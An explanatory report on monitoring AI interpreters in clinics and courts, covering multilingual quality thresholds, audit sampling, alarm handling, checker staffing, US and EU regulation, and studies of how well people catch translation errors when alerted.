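When only the mix of topics changes, the clinic can correct for it by reweighting the labelled sample. If sentences about cancer drugs made up 5% of the sample and now make up 20% of the traffic, the clinic can give each of those labelled sentences a weight of 4 and reduce the weight of the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds again, as long as errors are as likely as before within each topic. Reweighting doesn't work for a language that is missing from the sample.

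Even a sample with every language in it can leave some languages poorly protected. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) used a related method, conformal prediction, to put a range around each score from the reference-based metric COMET that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. When they calibrated one of their methods on 16 language pairs together, the range contained the rating 99% of the time for English–Japanese but only 79% for Tamil–English. Calibrating each pair separately brought all 16 to between 88% and 91%.

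They had less success with the translations that people rated worst, which are the ones a monitor most needs to score correctly. For these, the range contained the human rating less than half the time, because such translations were rare and contributed little to the average. Zerva and Martins tried calibrating separately by quality, but a new translation has no human rating yet, so they had to sort it by its predicted score. This helped somewhat, but for the worst translations the range still contained the human rating far less than 90% of the time.

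### One threshold for many languages

If a clinic serves speakers of ten languages, a single threshold could flag a much larger share of translations in some languages than in others. In *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of rated translations for Indian languages, people rated the worst 30% of English–Hindi translations at 79.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 100. For Nepali–English, the corresponding rating was 25.0. A threshold of 70 would flag fewer than 30% of the Hindi translations and considerably more of the Nepali ones.

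That could be reasonable if the Nepali translations really were worse. To separate bias from quality, *XQ-MEval* (2026) compares translations with the same number of errors in nine languages, including Spanish, Vietnamese, Lao and Sinhala. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into professional translations from English, native speakers removed unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest to make translations with zero to five errors. Automatic metrics gave different scores to equally faulty translations in different languages. Each added error also lowered the score more in some languages than in others, so adding a fixed number of points for each language would not fix the problem. The researchers instead rescaled each language's scores so that the distributions matched, which reduced the differences. The errors are artificial, so the bias in real translations may be larger or smaller.

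Some detectors give low scores even to good translations. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reference-free evaluators on professional human translations in 41,412 language directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, MetricX had the highest average score, 0.62, and COMET Kiwi averaged 0.33. With the clinic's threshold of 0.70, either would probably stop a large share of good translations in many languages. Scores were generally higher when the evaluator's developers listed the target language as supported. No evaluator was reliable in every direction, and averaging several of them weakened the signal from the best one.

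This test can only reveal false alarms. An evaluator that gave every text a perfect score would get the best result but miss every error. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that high scores on good translations are necessary but don't prove that a detector works. They recommend choosing both the evaluator and the threshold separately for each translation direction.

### Separate thresholds and their limits

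The most detailed evidence on thresholds in many languages comes from a study of typed decisions, not translation. In a typed decision, a model picks one option from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on identifying which of 59 options matched what a user wanted from a voice assistant. Each model received the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages. The software would act on the top option if its probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise it would pass the request to a person.

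For example, OpenAI's model correctly understood "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer. When a model answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

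For a monitor, this is a difference in false alarm rates. In English, 28% of the OpenAI model's correct answers fell below the threshold, compared with 49% in Swahili. Answers that passed had error rates of at most 8.2% in every language, so the single threshold mainly meant that speakers of other languages lost time. A standard test of whether this model's probabilities were accurate found no difference between English and any other language, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

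Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for an error rate of 5% among the requests that passed. The share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English than the average for the other languages. Separate thresholds can equalise the risk, but the model remains worse at recognising its own correct answers in Swahili than in English.

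Translating the requests into English first nearly eliminated the difference at the 0.9 threshold, leaving a gap of 0.8 to 1.4 points. A translation monitor can't use this remedy as easily, because it is supposed to check the translation.

Separate thresholds also require labelled examples in every language. When Yao and colleagues chose the threshold that met the 5% target on a sample, it exceeded the target on new requests about half the time, even with 500 labels per language. This is expected, because such a threshold has no safety margin. A stricter method with a margin needs more labels. With 300 per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63% and 55% of attempts for two of the models, but only 11% for the third. When it found none, every request had to go to a person.

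They also cite a study of text classification in African languages, in which one shared threshold met its 90% target on average but reached only 77.5% for Somali. Setting a separate threshold for each language fixed this, using 100 to 200 labels per language.

The detector may also work less well in some languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on factual questions, again not on translation. On questions about capitals, the language models' accuracy fell by an average of 66% from English to Urdu. The AUC of one detector, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal values, fell by only 11%, from 79 to about 70.

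That comparison understates the detector's drop, because an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing. Measured from 50, the detector lost about 30% of its advantage, which is still a smaller drop than the models' own. But these detectors had learned from examples in the language they were tested on. When Datta and colleagues trained such detectors only on English, the detectors' AUC in the other languages was lower by 19% (German) to 34% (Urdu). Training on all the languages together removed nearly all of this loss. A vendor that has trained its monitor only on English and Spanish should therefore not expect it to work in Urdu without Urdu examples.

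### Auditing segments that raised no alarm

To find the errors that the monitor missed, the clinic has to audit a random sample of the released segments.

If the share of released segments with an error is $q$, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of segments contain errors, the chance that an audit of 300 finds none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit of 300 segments that finds no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a clean audit of $n$ segments, the upper limit at the same confidence is about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, the clinic would have to check about 9,000 released segments and find no errors. Assuming each segment takes a minute to check, that would take 150 hours, compared with five hours for 300 segments.

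Finding no errors in an audit of 300 released segments gives the clinic only a rough estimate of its monitor's miss rate. In 10,000 segments, the clinic's original monitor raises 1,140 alarms, 160 of them real, and releases 8,860 segments, 40 of which are faulty. The error rate among released segments is 0.45%, so an audit of 300 has about a one in four chance of finding no errors. The clinic could then conclude only that the released segments probably contain fewer than 89 errors. Given the 160 errors the monitor caught, its miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 36%, while the true rate is 20%.

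The clinic can find more errors with the same effort by checking more of the segments that only just passed. Suppose 860 of the released segments scored just above the threshold and 8,000 scored well above it. The clinic could audit one in four of the first group and one in 40 of the second, or 415 segments in all. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found in the first group as four and each in the second as 40. The clinic still needs to check the second group because some dangerous errors score well. The kidney sentence, for example, would have been in that group if it had scored 0.82 instead of 0.64.

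Each language needs its own audit too. If the clinic divides 300 segments equally among six languages and finds no errors, it can be confident only that the error rate in any one language is below about 6%.

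## What happens after an alarm

When the monitor raises an alarm, the software has to release, replace or hold the segment. An operator has five main responses, which the table lists from cheapest to most expensive. The delays are rough estimates.

| Response | Extra delay | Works best for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the doubtful words | None | Names and single words, on a screen | The listener only hears the translation, or all of it is wrong |
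| Ask the speaker to rephrase | About 10 seconds | Ambiguous words, misheard speech, sentences cut in half | The model barely knows the language |
| Retry, or switch to another system | One to a few seconds | Refusals, loops, wrong language, detached output | Both attempts contain the same error |
| Hold the segment for a human check | About a minute | Doses, lost negations, omissions | No checker is free, or the listener has already heard it |
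| Hand the conversation to a human interpreter | Minutes, or longer for rare languages | Repeated alarms, confusion, consent to treatment | No interpreter is available |

If the patient reads the kidney sentence on a screen with "Mantenga" (keep) highlighted, they can ask whether to keep taking the drug or stop. But the highlight only helps if they know what it means and decide to ask.

Rephrasing works well when the original wording caused the fault. For example, saying "Stop taking the kidney medicine" instead of "Hold the kidney medicine" removes the ambiguity. Repeating a sentence also gives the speech recogniser a second chance to transcribe "fifteen" correctly. However, with the clinic's original monitor, the doctor would have to rephrase about one sentence in nine, usually because of a false alarm.

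The software can retry the translation first, since the speaker doesn't have to do anything. Retrying fixed many of the flagged translations in the German–English experiment. The monitor should score the new translation too, and a person should still check it if the speaker gave a dose or a warning.

The last two responses need a person. A human check suits an isolated fault, while a run of alarms suggests that the system can't handle the speaker, the subject or the language. The clinic could hand over the conversation to a person after three alarms in ten segments. If the monitor has a false alarm rate of 10% and its alarms are independent, about 7% of fault-free ten-segment stretches would trigger a handover by chance. If half the segments were faulty and the monitor caught 80% of the faults, about 90% of stretches would trigger one.

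Either person should also be able to request a handover without an alarm. In the Kansas traffic stop, the driver said nine times that he did not understand. A simple search for that phrase would have shown the need for an interpreter better than any score for a single sentence.

### Switching to a stronger system

In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested deferral, a version of the third response. A small model translates everything, a QE model scores the results, and a larger model retranslates the lowest-scoring sentences. The small and large models were versions of Tower with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the QE model was COMET Kiwi.

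Across 11 language pairs, the combination of a small and a large translation model matched the large model's average quality, as scored by the automatic metric MetricX, when it deferred 50% to 60% of the sentences to the large model. Choosing those sentences by their length or by the small model's log-probability worked about as well as choosing them at random. People also rated both models' translations of 500 sentences into Spanish and Japanese. By these ratings, the combination was statistically indistinguishable from the large model when it deferred only 30% to 50% of the sentences.

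Deferral saves computing because the small model is so much cheaper to run. If the models have $N_S$ and $N_L$ parameters and the QE model has $N_{QE}$, the combination needs less computing than the large model alone as long as the share of deferred sentences is below

$$1 - \frac{N_S + N_{QE}}{N_L}$$

With a QE model of 0.5 billion parameters, the limit is 1 − 7.5/70, or 89%.

The large model scored better on only 43% of individual sentences. On the rest, it tied with the small model or did worse. So a stronger system, though better on average, won't necessarily fix a particular flagged sentence. Farinhas and colleagues measured average quality, not dangerous errors, so their results don't show how often the larger model would have corrected "Mantenga". Two models from the same developer may well share that error.

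A live AI interpreter couldn't copy the method exactly, because Farinhas and colleagues ranked a whole batch of finished translations and deferred the worst, whereas a live monitor has to decide about each segment as it arrives. A deferred segment also has to wait for the small model, the QE model and the large model in turn. The operator could avoid some of this delay by running both translation models from the start, but would lose the savings.

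Smartling, which sells translation software, says its software uses an embedding model to compare the meaning of a language model's translation with the source. If the similarity suggests a hallucination, the software sends the text to a second translation provider. If the second translation also looks like a hallucination, or the customer has not set up a second provider, the software opens an issue. Someone then has to type in a translation or send the text to a human translator or another provider.

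This sequence is designed for text that can wait, such as web pages. It also has the weaknesses of embeddings, so it should catch an invented sentence but could easily miss 5 mg mistranslated as 50 mg.

When another program requests translations directly, Smartling instead returns the suspect translation with an error message, and the customer's software determines what happens next. If a developer built an AI interpreter on such a service and forgot to handle the error message, the interpreter would read the suspect translation aloud.

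### What the checker needs

A checker who joins in the middle of a conversation has to understand it within seconds. A score of 0.64 and two lines of text are not enough. The software should send:

- **The audio of the segment.** The checker can then hear whether the doctor said "fifteen" or "fifty", and whether "you stopped taking it" was a question.
- **The transcript and the translation, side by side.** If the monitor marked any words, the checker should see the marks.
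- **The reason for the alarm.** "The source has 5 and the translation has 50" tells the checker where to look. For a possible omission, the software should point to the missing words in the source.
- **The preceding turns, with the name or role of each speaker.** Without them, the checker can't tell whether "its" refers to North Korea or Iran.
- **What the listener has already heard.** If the patient has heard the faulty version, the checker has to correct it aloud as well as replace it.

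The checker should also be able to release the translation, correct it, ask the speaker a question or take over the conversation. For example, a doctor's instruction to "Take it as before" may be translated perfectly, but the checker may still need to ask the doctor what "before" means.

The speed and quality of the connection to the checker also matter. In a presentation published by CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, an emergency doctor says it sometimes takes ten minutes to find a cordless handset to call an interpreter. The phones in that department also have poor signal. If the AI interpreter's own device can connect the checker, nobody has to look for a handset. For remote interpreting by audio, the US health regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, calls for clear voices and a high-quality connection without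 lags or irregular pauses.

Sending earlier turns of the conversation to a human checker raises a privacy problem. The checker may know the patient, especially in a small language community. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, advises health providers generally to request a different interpreter if the interpreter and patient know each other. The software should therefore tell the checker who the patient is, or tell the patient the checker's name, before it plays any of the conversation.

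### What both parties hear while they wait

The doctor and patient both need to know a check is under way. Otherwise, the patient may mistake the silence for hesitation, and the doctor may assume the patient has heard the translation. A short message can tell them both that a person is checking the translation, roughly how long the check will take, and how to ask for a human interpreter instead.

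The clinic should have a professional translate these messages in advance, because the AI interpreter that just failed might also mistranslate the apology. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American state courts from the National Center for State Courts, recommends professional translation for notices about the limits of machine translation. It also recommends telling people that they can always ask for a human.

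If the doctor keeps talking during the check, the software should hold the later segments too. "But carry on with the other tablets" makes little sense to a patient who has not yet heard which tablets to stop. In simultaneous interpreting, the patient may hear the faulty sentence before the alarm goes off. In that case, the waiting message has to tell them not to act on it.

### How many checkers a service needs

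Suppose a large interpreting service gets 800 alarms an hour and each check takes 45 seconds. The work adds up to

$$a = \frac{800 \times 45}{3600} = 10$$

so it would keep 10 checkers busy all the time. Ten are still not enough. Alarms arrive irregularly, and time that a checker spends idle in a quiet minute can't be saved for a busy one. With exactly 10 checkers, the queue would tend to keep growing.

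Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula. It assumes that calls arrive at random and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. With $c$ checkers, the probability $C$ that an alarm has to wait and the mean wait $W$ in seconds are

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}} \qquad\qquad W = \frac{45\,C}{c-a}$$

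| Checkers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Alarms that have to wait | Mean wait before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 31 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 10 seconds |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 4 seconds |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 2 seconds |

Adding three checkers, for a total of 14, cuts the mean wait from 31 seconds to 2. The wait is also sensitive to the length of each check. If reading the preceding turns adds 5 seconds to each check, the mean wait with 14 checkers rises to almost 6 seconds.

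These figures assume that any checker can take any alarm, which is realistic only for a single language pair. If the alarms are split evenly over ten language pairs with separate staff, each pair gets 80 an hour, enough to keep one checker busy. With two checkers per pair, the mean wait would be 15 seconds. Cutting it to 2 seconds would take three per pair, or 30 in total, each idle two-thirds of the time.

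Real demand varies by language. In the year to March 2026, the interpreting service run by BSO, part of Northern Ireland's health system, counted 1,674 requests for Polish in one health trust, 1,249 for Arabic and 155 for Romanian, the tenth most requested language. If the 800 alarms were divided among the trust's top ten languages in proportion to these requests, the service would need about 32 checkers to keep the wait to around 2 seconds or less in each language. Polish would need six checkers and Romanian two, who would each be busy 14% of the time. Using checkers who know several languages, or sharing a pool among many hospitals, would reduce the total.

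Those checkers would serve about 30 conversations at a time, assuming a segment normally takes 10 seconds of conversation. The clinic's original monitor raises 114 alarms per 1,000 segments, so 800 alarms an hour come from about 7,000 segments an hour. Holding 11.4% of segments for 47 seconds raises the average time per segment to 15.4 seconds, so each conversation gets through about 234 segments an hour.

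With ten separate language teams, the service would employ about one checker for every conversation, so it might as well have the checkers interpret. It would need some extra interpreters for busy periods, but patients would not have to wait 47 seconds after every minute and a half of talk.

If a better monitor cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the same 7,000 segments would produce about 180 alarms an hour instead of 800. Five checkers could then handle them with a mean wait of under 2 seconds if the alarms all came from a single language pair. Ten separate language teams would still need 20 checkers, two each, because one each would leave a mean wait of 13 seconds. For services that cover many languages, reducing false alarms therefore reduces staffing by less than the drop in alarms suggests.

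Even 20 would be hard to find in many places. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters (Austin, 2026, *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*).

### When no checker is free

The clinic has to decide in advance how long a segment may wait in the queue and what happens if it waits longer. If the limit is 20 seconds, 3% of alarms would exceed it with 14 checkers on duty, and 44% would exceed it with 11. When there is a queue, the software should put doses and warnings ahead of small talk.

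After the limit, the software can keep holding the segment or release it with a warning. For a routine appointment, holding is usually safer. The doctor can rephrase, use a sentence a professional translated earlier, or postpone that part of the conversation until an interpreter is available. For a remark about the weather, the software can release the translation and mark it as unchecked.

In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a doubtful translation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the example of a paramedic who must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. It may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation "as soon as practicable."

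The US regulation treats untrained human helpers in a similar way. In an emergency, a clinic may rely temporarily on an accompanying adult or child if no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The interpreter who arrives must then confirm or supplement what was said. An AI interpreter's log would make this much easier, because the human interpreter could read the earlier exchanges, starting with those that raised alarms.

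### The US health rule

For some messages, US law requires a human review whether or not a monitor raises an alarm. As of July 2026, eCFR lists three situations in which a qualified human translator must review a machine translation used in health care:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

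The kidney sentence arguably meets all three conditions. The regulation makes no exception for translations with a high quality score, so a clinic that checks only flagged segments would violate it when translating such text.

Spoken interpreting is harder to classify. The HHS letter describes machine translation as "text based", but Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the definition in the proposed rule mentioned that some systems have audio input or output. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI.

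For live conversation, the more important requirement is that the clinic must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. The definition of "qualified" covers accuracy, impartiality and professional ethics, including confidentiality. Patients can decline the offer. On a cautious reading, a clinic can use an AI interpreter if the patient prefers it, or until a human arrives, but can't make it the only option.

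The rule is still in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, which a federal court struck down in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS, the US health department, confirmed that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include language access.

According to Sheppard Mullin, HHS declined a request in 2024 to require a human check of every machine translation, and it did not require clinics to tell patients when they use machine translation. In a non-binding guidance letter later that year, HHS said that patients should get a warning about possible errors when no review is required.

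Some states have added their own requirements. Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in health care, and California requires AI communications to carry a disclaimer unless a human has reviewed them. A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. It was pending in the state senate in May 2026.

HHS based the requirement for human review on studies in which, by its account, error rates were always too high for real use. Those studies predate current models. The rule applies equally to Spanish and Burmese, but the more recent tests described earlier weaken the original argument for Spanish. The argument is still strong for Burmese, where Feinberg and colleagues found that potentially harmful errors were common.

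### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only those, so that people can oversee them during use (European Commission, *Article 14* page, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The people responsible must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override or ignore the output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

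Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene, but not that anyone check every output, so an AI interpreter with a monitor, a way to hold segments and a button for calling a human would fit it well. The US rule depends instead on whether a particular message is important.

Whether an AI interpreter counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is used for. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the areas listed in Annex III of the Act include law enforcement, migration, asylum, the administration of justice and access to essential services. Interpreting is not a separate area, and ordinary medical consultations don't obviously belong in any of those listed. Even within these areas, some translation is not high-risk. Recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that poses little risk.

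An AI interpreter in an asylum interview is a harder case. An officer may judge an applicant's credibility by small differences between two accounts, and the interpreter could create those differences. That seems much more than preparation, but whether the system counts as high-risk is unsettled. The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are not binding and have no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Under the draft, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the Act's requirements by hiring checkers.

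The EU has also postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Guidance from courts and interpreters

Spulak's guide for US state courts is stricter than either law. It advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom. Outside the courtroom, staff may use it for short, simple exchanges, such as telling someone where the bathroom is. But even directions can be risky. If a mistranslation sends someone to the wrong courtroom, they could miss a hearing and lose their case or face arrest.

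Spulak also warns that a simple exchange can gradually become a complex one. Someone who asks where to find the self-help centre may go on to explain that their landlord is evicting them. The guide recommends training staff to recognise the change and setting criteria for when to stop using the machine. A monitor that scores only translation quality would not detect the change, because every sentence could be translated correctly. The software would need a second alarm, triggered by the subject of the conversation.

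In one court's pilot, the system often translated "court" as a place to play sports. The staff didn't speak the language, so they couldn't work out why visitors were confused. Spulak recommends keeping a record of inputs and outputs and giving people a way to complain, which would help a court find errors that neither party recognised at the time.

Spulak reports that the SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines on AI in interpreting, recommends informed consent and a way to switch between AI and a human interpreter at any time. The American Translators Association holds that even systems customised for one organisation need human review. To translate documents, the court in Orange County, California, adapted a commercial product to legal vocabulary in Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the results. The State Justice Institute, which funds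 projects in state courts, reports that this improved accuracy, lowered costs and sped up cases.

These bodies represent or employ the people whose work AI might replace, so they have an interest in the outcome. But this doesn't weaken their main technical argument that someone who can't read both languages can't spot a mistake.

### Whether some messages should always go to a person

Alarm-triggered checking sends a segment to a person when the segment looks wrong. The alternative is to send every segment that matters, however good it looks. The US health rule takes the second approach. *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns* (Chang, 2026) describes 35 legal and community groups in California that also favor it and want courts to stop using AI-generated translations that no qualified person has reviewed.

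The main argument for checking by content is that monitors are least reliable where errors could do the most harm. A translation that drops a "not" or gives the wrong dose can still be fluent and score well. If a human checks every dose, catching dose errors no longer depends on the monitor. A human interpreter who follows the whole conversation can also notice problems that no sentence-level score would reveal, such as a patient who keeps saying yes without understanding.

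In North West London, staff often give discharge information to families in English or through informal, unverified translation, according to Imperial College London. For these families, an AI interpreter with a monitor that raises alarms may be a large improvement, even if the monitor misses some errors. *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland*, in Digital Health, reports that a hospital trust there ran a six-month trial of translation devices, partly for patients who arrive without a booked interpreter. The columnist Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation* that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places, but this doesn't follow for a courtroom, where people usually have time to find an interpreter and a single word can decide the case.

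Cost is another reason. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*).

Human interpreters also make mistakes. CIOL's presentation describes a 911 call in Portland, Oregon, in 2011 from a Spanish-speaking man whose wife was having trouble breathing. The interpreter got the postcode wrong, so the ambulance went to the wrong address. The woman stopped breathing while they waited. A rule that compares numbers might have caught this error, so there is a case for monitoring human interpreters too.

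The cost of checking every segment with high-risk content can be estimated with an invented example. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 segments contain a dose, a warning or something similar, and that 4 of these are faulty. The original monitor flags about 13 of the 100, including 3.2 of the faulty ones on average. The other 87 contain the remaining 0.8, so the checker would have to check about 109 more segments for each additional faulty one. If each check costs $2 and the checker catches 80% of faults, each additional fault prevented costs about $270. That is well below the $5,000 of harm assumed earlier for an error in the dose of a dangerous drug.

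On these figures, the clinic should check every dose and warning and use alarms for everything else. But this would raise the total number of checks from 114 to about 201 per 1,000 segments, so the clinic would need far more checkers. It could offset some of the increase by reducing false alarms among the other 900 segments.

Checking by content is also difficult in practice, because someone has to define which messages matter and software has to recognise them. Sheppard Mullin expects many health care documents to meet at least one of the rule's three conditions. If most messages in a consultation need checking, it makes no sense to check them one at a time, and the clinic should book a human interpreter from the start.

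Once a human interpreter takes over, AI can support them. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) describes Intercall, a product that shows interpreters a live transcript and translation in both languages while they work. It is meant to help them catch names, numbers and terms they might miss under pressure. The article is promotional, and the interpreter would still have to notice errors in the on-screen text.

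## Whether people catch the error once alerted

The cost calculations assumed that a checker catches 80% of the errors they are shown, but that figure was invented. Measured rates are mostly lower and depend heavily on whether the person who gets the alarm can read both languages.

### Users who know one language

A clinic could save money by sending alarms to the doctor instead of an interpreter, but the doctor would then have to judge a translation they can't read.

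Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, measured what people notice when nothing alerts them to an error. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read her messages in Spanish with an English translation, rated the translation, and picked the photograph that matched the message. In one case, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs from many languages") was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The mistranslation pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

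Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed only bad English. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones, even when the English was odd, as in "a bristle instrument". There were only 63 visitors in this group, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Visitors were about as confident in their choice of photograph when the translation was wrong as when it was right.

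In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two aids for doctors judging machine translations. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first unaided and then with one of the aids. Thirty saw a label, based on the score of the QE model COMET-QE, that rated the translation as consistent with the source, retaining most of its meaning, or preserving only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated nine as posing a moderate or greater clinical risk.

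The main measure was accuracy weighted by confidence. Doctors gained points for a correct decision and lost points for a wrong one, in proportion to their confidence, so scores could range from −100 to 100. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, or about 0.6 standard deviations, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

The dangerous sentences gave the opposite result. The paper lists the results for six of the nine risky translations, and doctors were right to withhold all six:

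| Sentence | Clinical risk | Withheld after seeing a back-translation | Withheld after seeing a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis with three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Explanation of why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
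| Painkiller, with a warning not to drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

On average, doctors with back-translations caught 87% of these errors and doctors with labels caught 46%. Much of the difference was due to the labels. COMET-QE rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the source and five, including both high-risk ones, as retaining most of the meaning. It gave only two the worst label. The doctors with labels still did better overall because they were more willing to hand over good translations, while back-translation made doctors more suspicious of both good and bad translations.

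The doctors also had less confidence in back-translation, the aid that caught more of the dangerous errors. They rated their confidence in using it at work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the labels. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test this.

### Four kinds of feedback compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar experiment with newer tools. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the results of 72. Each participant read 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information and decided whether each was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual review. Half were safe, and most of the others contained a serious error taken from a set of deliberately altered translations.

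Participants judged each translation unaided, then again with one of four kinds of feedback, so there were 18 people in each group:

- Error highlights from xCOMET coloured the suspect Spanish words by severity.
- A short explanation from Llama 3 70B assessed the translation in English.
- A back-translation from Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table listed questions about the English text, each with one answer taken from the original and one from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched.

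| Feedback | Correct decisions, unaided | Correct decisions, with feedback | Faulty translations recognised, with feedback | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Participants recognised 51% of the faulty translations without help. Every type of feedback except highlights significantly improved their decisions. The question table was significantly better than highlights and explanations, but not significantly better than back-translation. The confidence-weighted score, on the same scale as the doctors', rose by 8 points with highlights, 12 with explanations, 20 with back-translation and 21 with the question table.

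The highlights failed because they marked words in Spanish, which the participants could not read. One participant called this "pointless". The explanations gave a verdict, and people followed it even when it was wrong, so the group given explanations abandoned correct decisions most often. The table and the back-translation gave people two English texts to compare for themselves.

Participants rated the explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations improved accuracy only about half as much as the other two. This and the doctors' preference for labels suggest that a clinic shouldn't choose its alarm screen by asking users which one they like.

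Even with the best feedback, participants would have shared 31% of the faulty translations. The question table can also miss the same errors as back-translation. For the kidney sentence, one question might be what the patient should do with the medicine, and both answers could be "hold it".

Doctors can avoid this problem by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words, as clinicians interviewed by Deng and colleagues often do. A patient who had heard "Mantenga" would probably say they will keep taking the medicine, and the doctor would notice the error even though the word "hold" never came up. The patient's answer passes through the same AI interpreter, so it could also be mistranslated, but this check tests what the patient understood instead of what the software wrote.

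### Professionals who know both languages

A bilingual checker can compare the source and the translation, but still misses many errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the 325 segments, such as a deleted "no", swapped numbers and a wrong chemical name.

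Six translators, three for each language, worked without highlights. Three other groups of six saw suspect words highlighted. The highlights came from other professionals' corrections for one group, from disagreement between repeated runs of the translation model with dropout for another, and from xCOMET for the third. Other translators then counted the major errors that remained in a random sample of 148 segments.

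| Version | Planted errors corrected, both languages | Major errors in the Italian sample | Major errors in the Dutch sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine translation | – | 55 | 39 |
| Corrected without highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Highlights from professionals | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Highlights from dropout runs | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Highlights from xCOMET | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Without highlights, the translators left 56% of the planted errors in place. With highlights, they left about 40%. Imperfect detection was only part of the cause, because the dropout method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages and the translators who saw its highlights corrected only 60% of them.

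The deleted "no" is the most worrying case for a clinic. The English said that researchers had found no significant differences between diagnoses, but the altered translation said that they had found some. Three of the six translators who worked without highlights corrected the error. Both automatic methods highlighted it, but only two of six translators in one group and three of six in the other corrected it.

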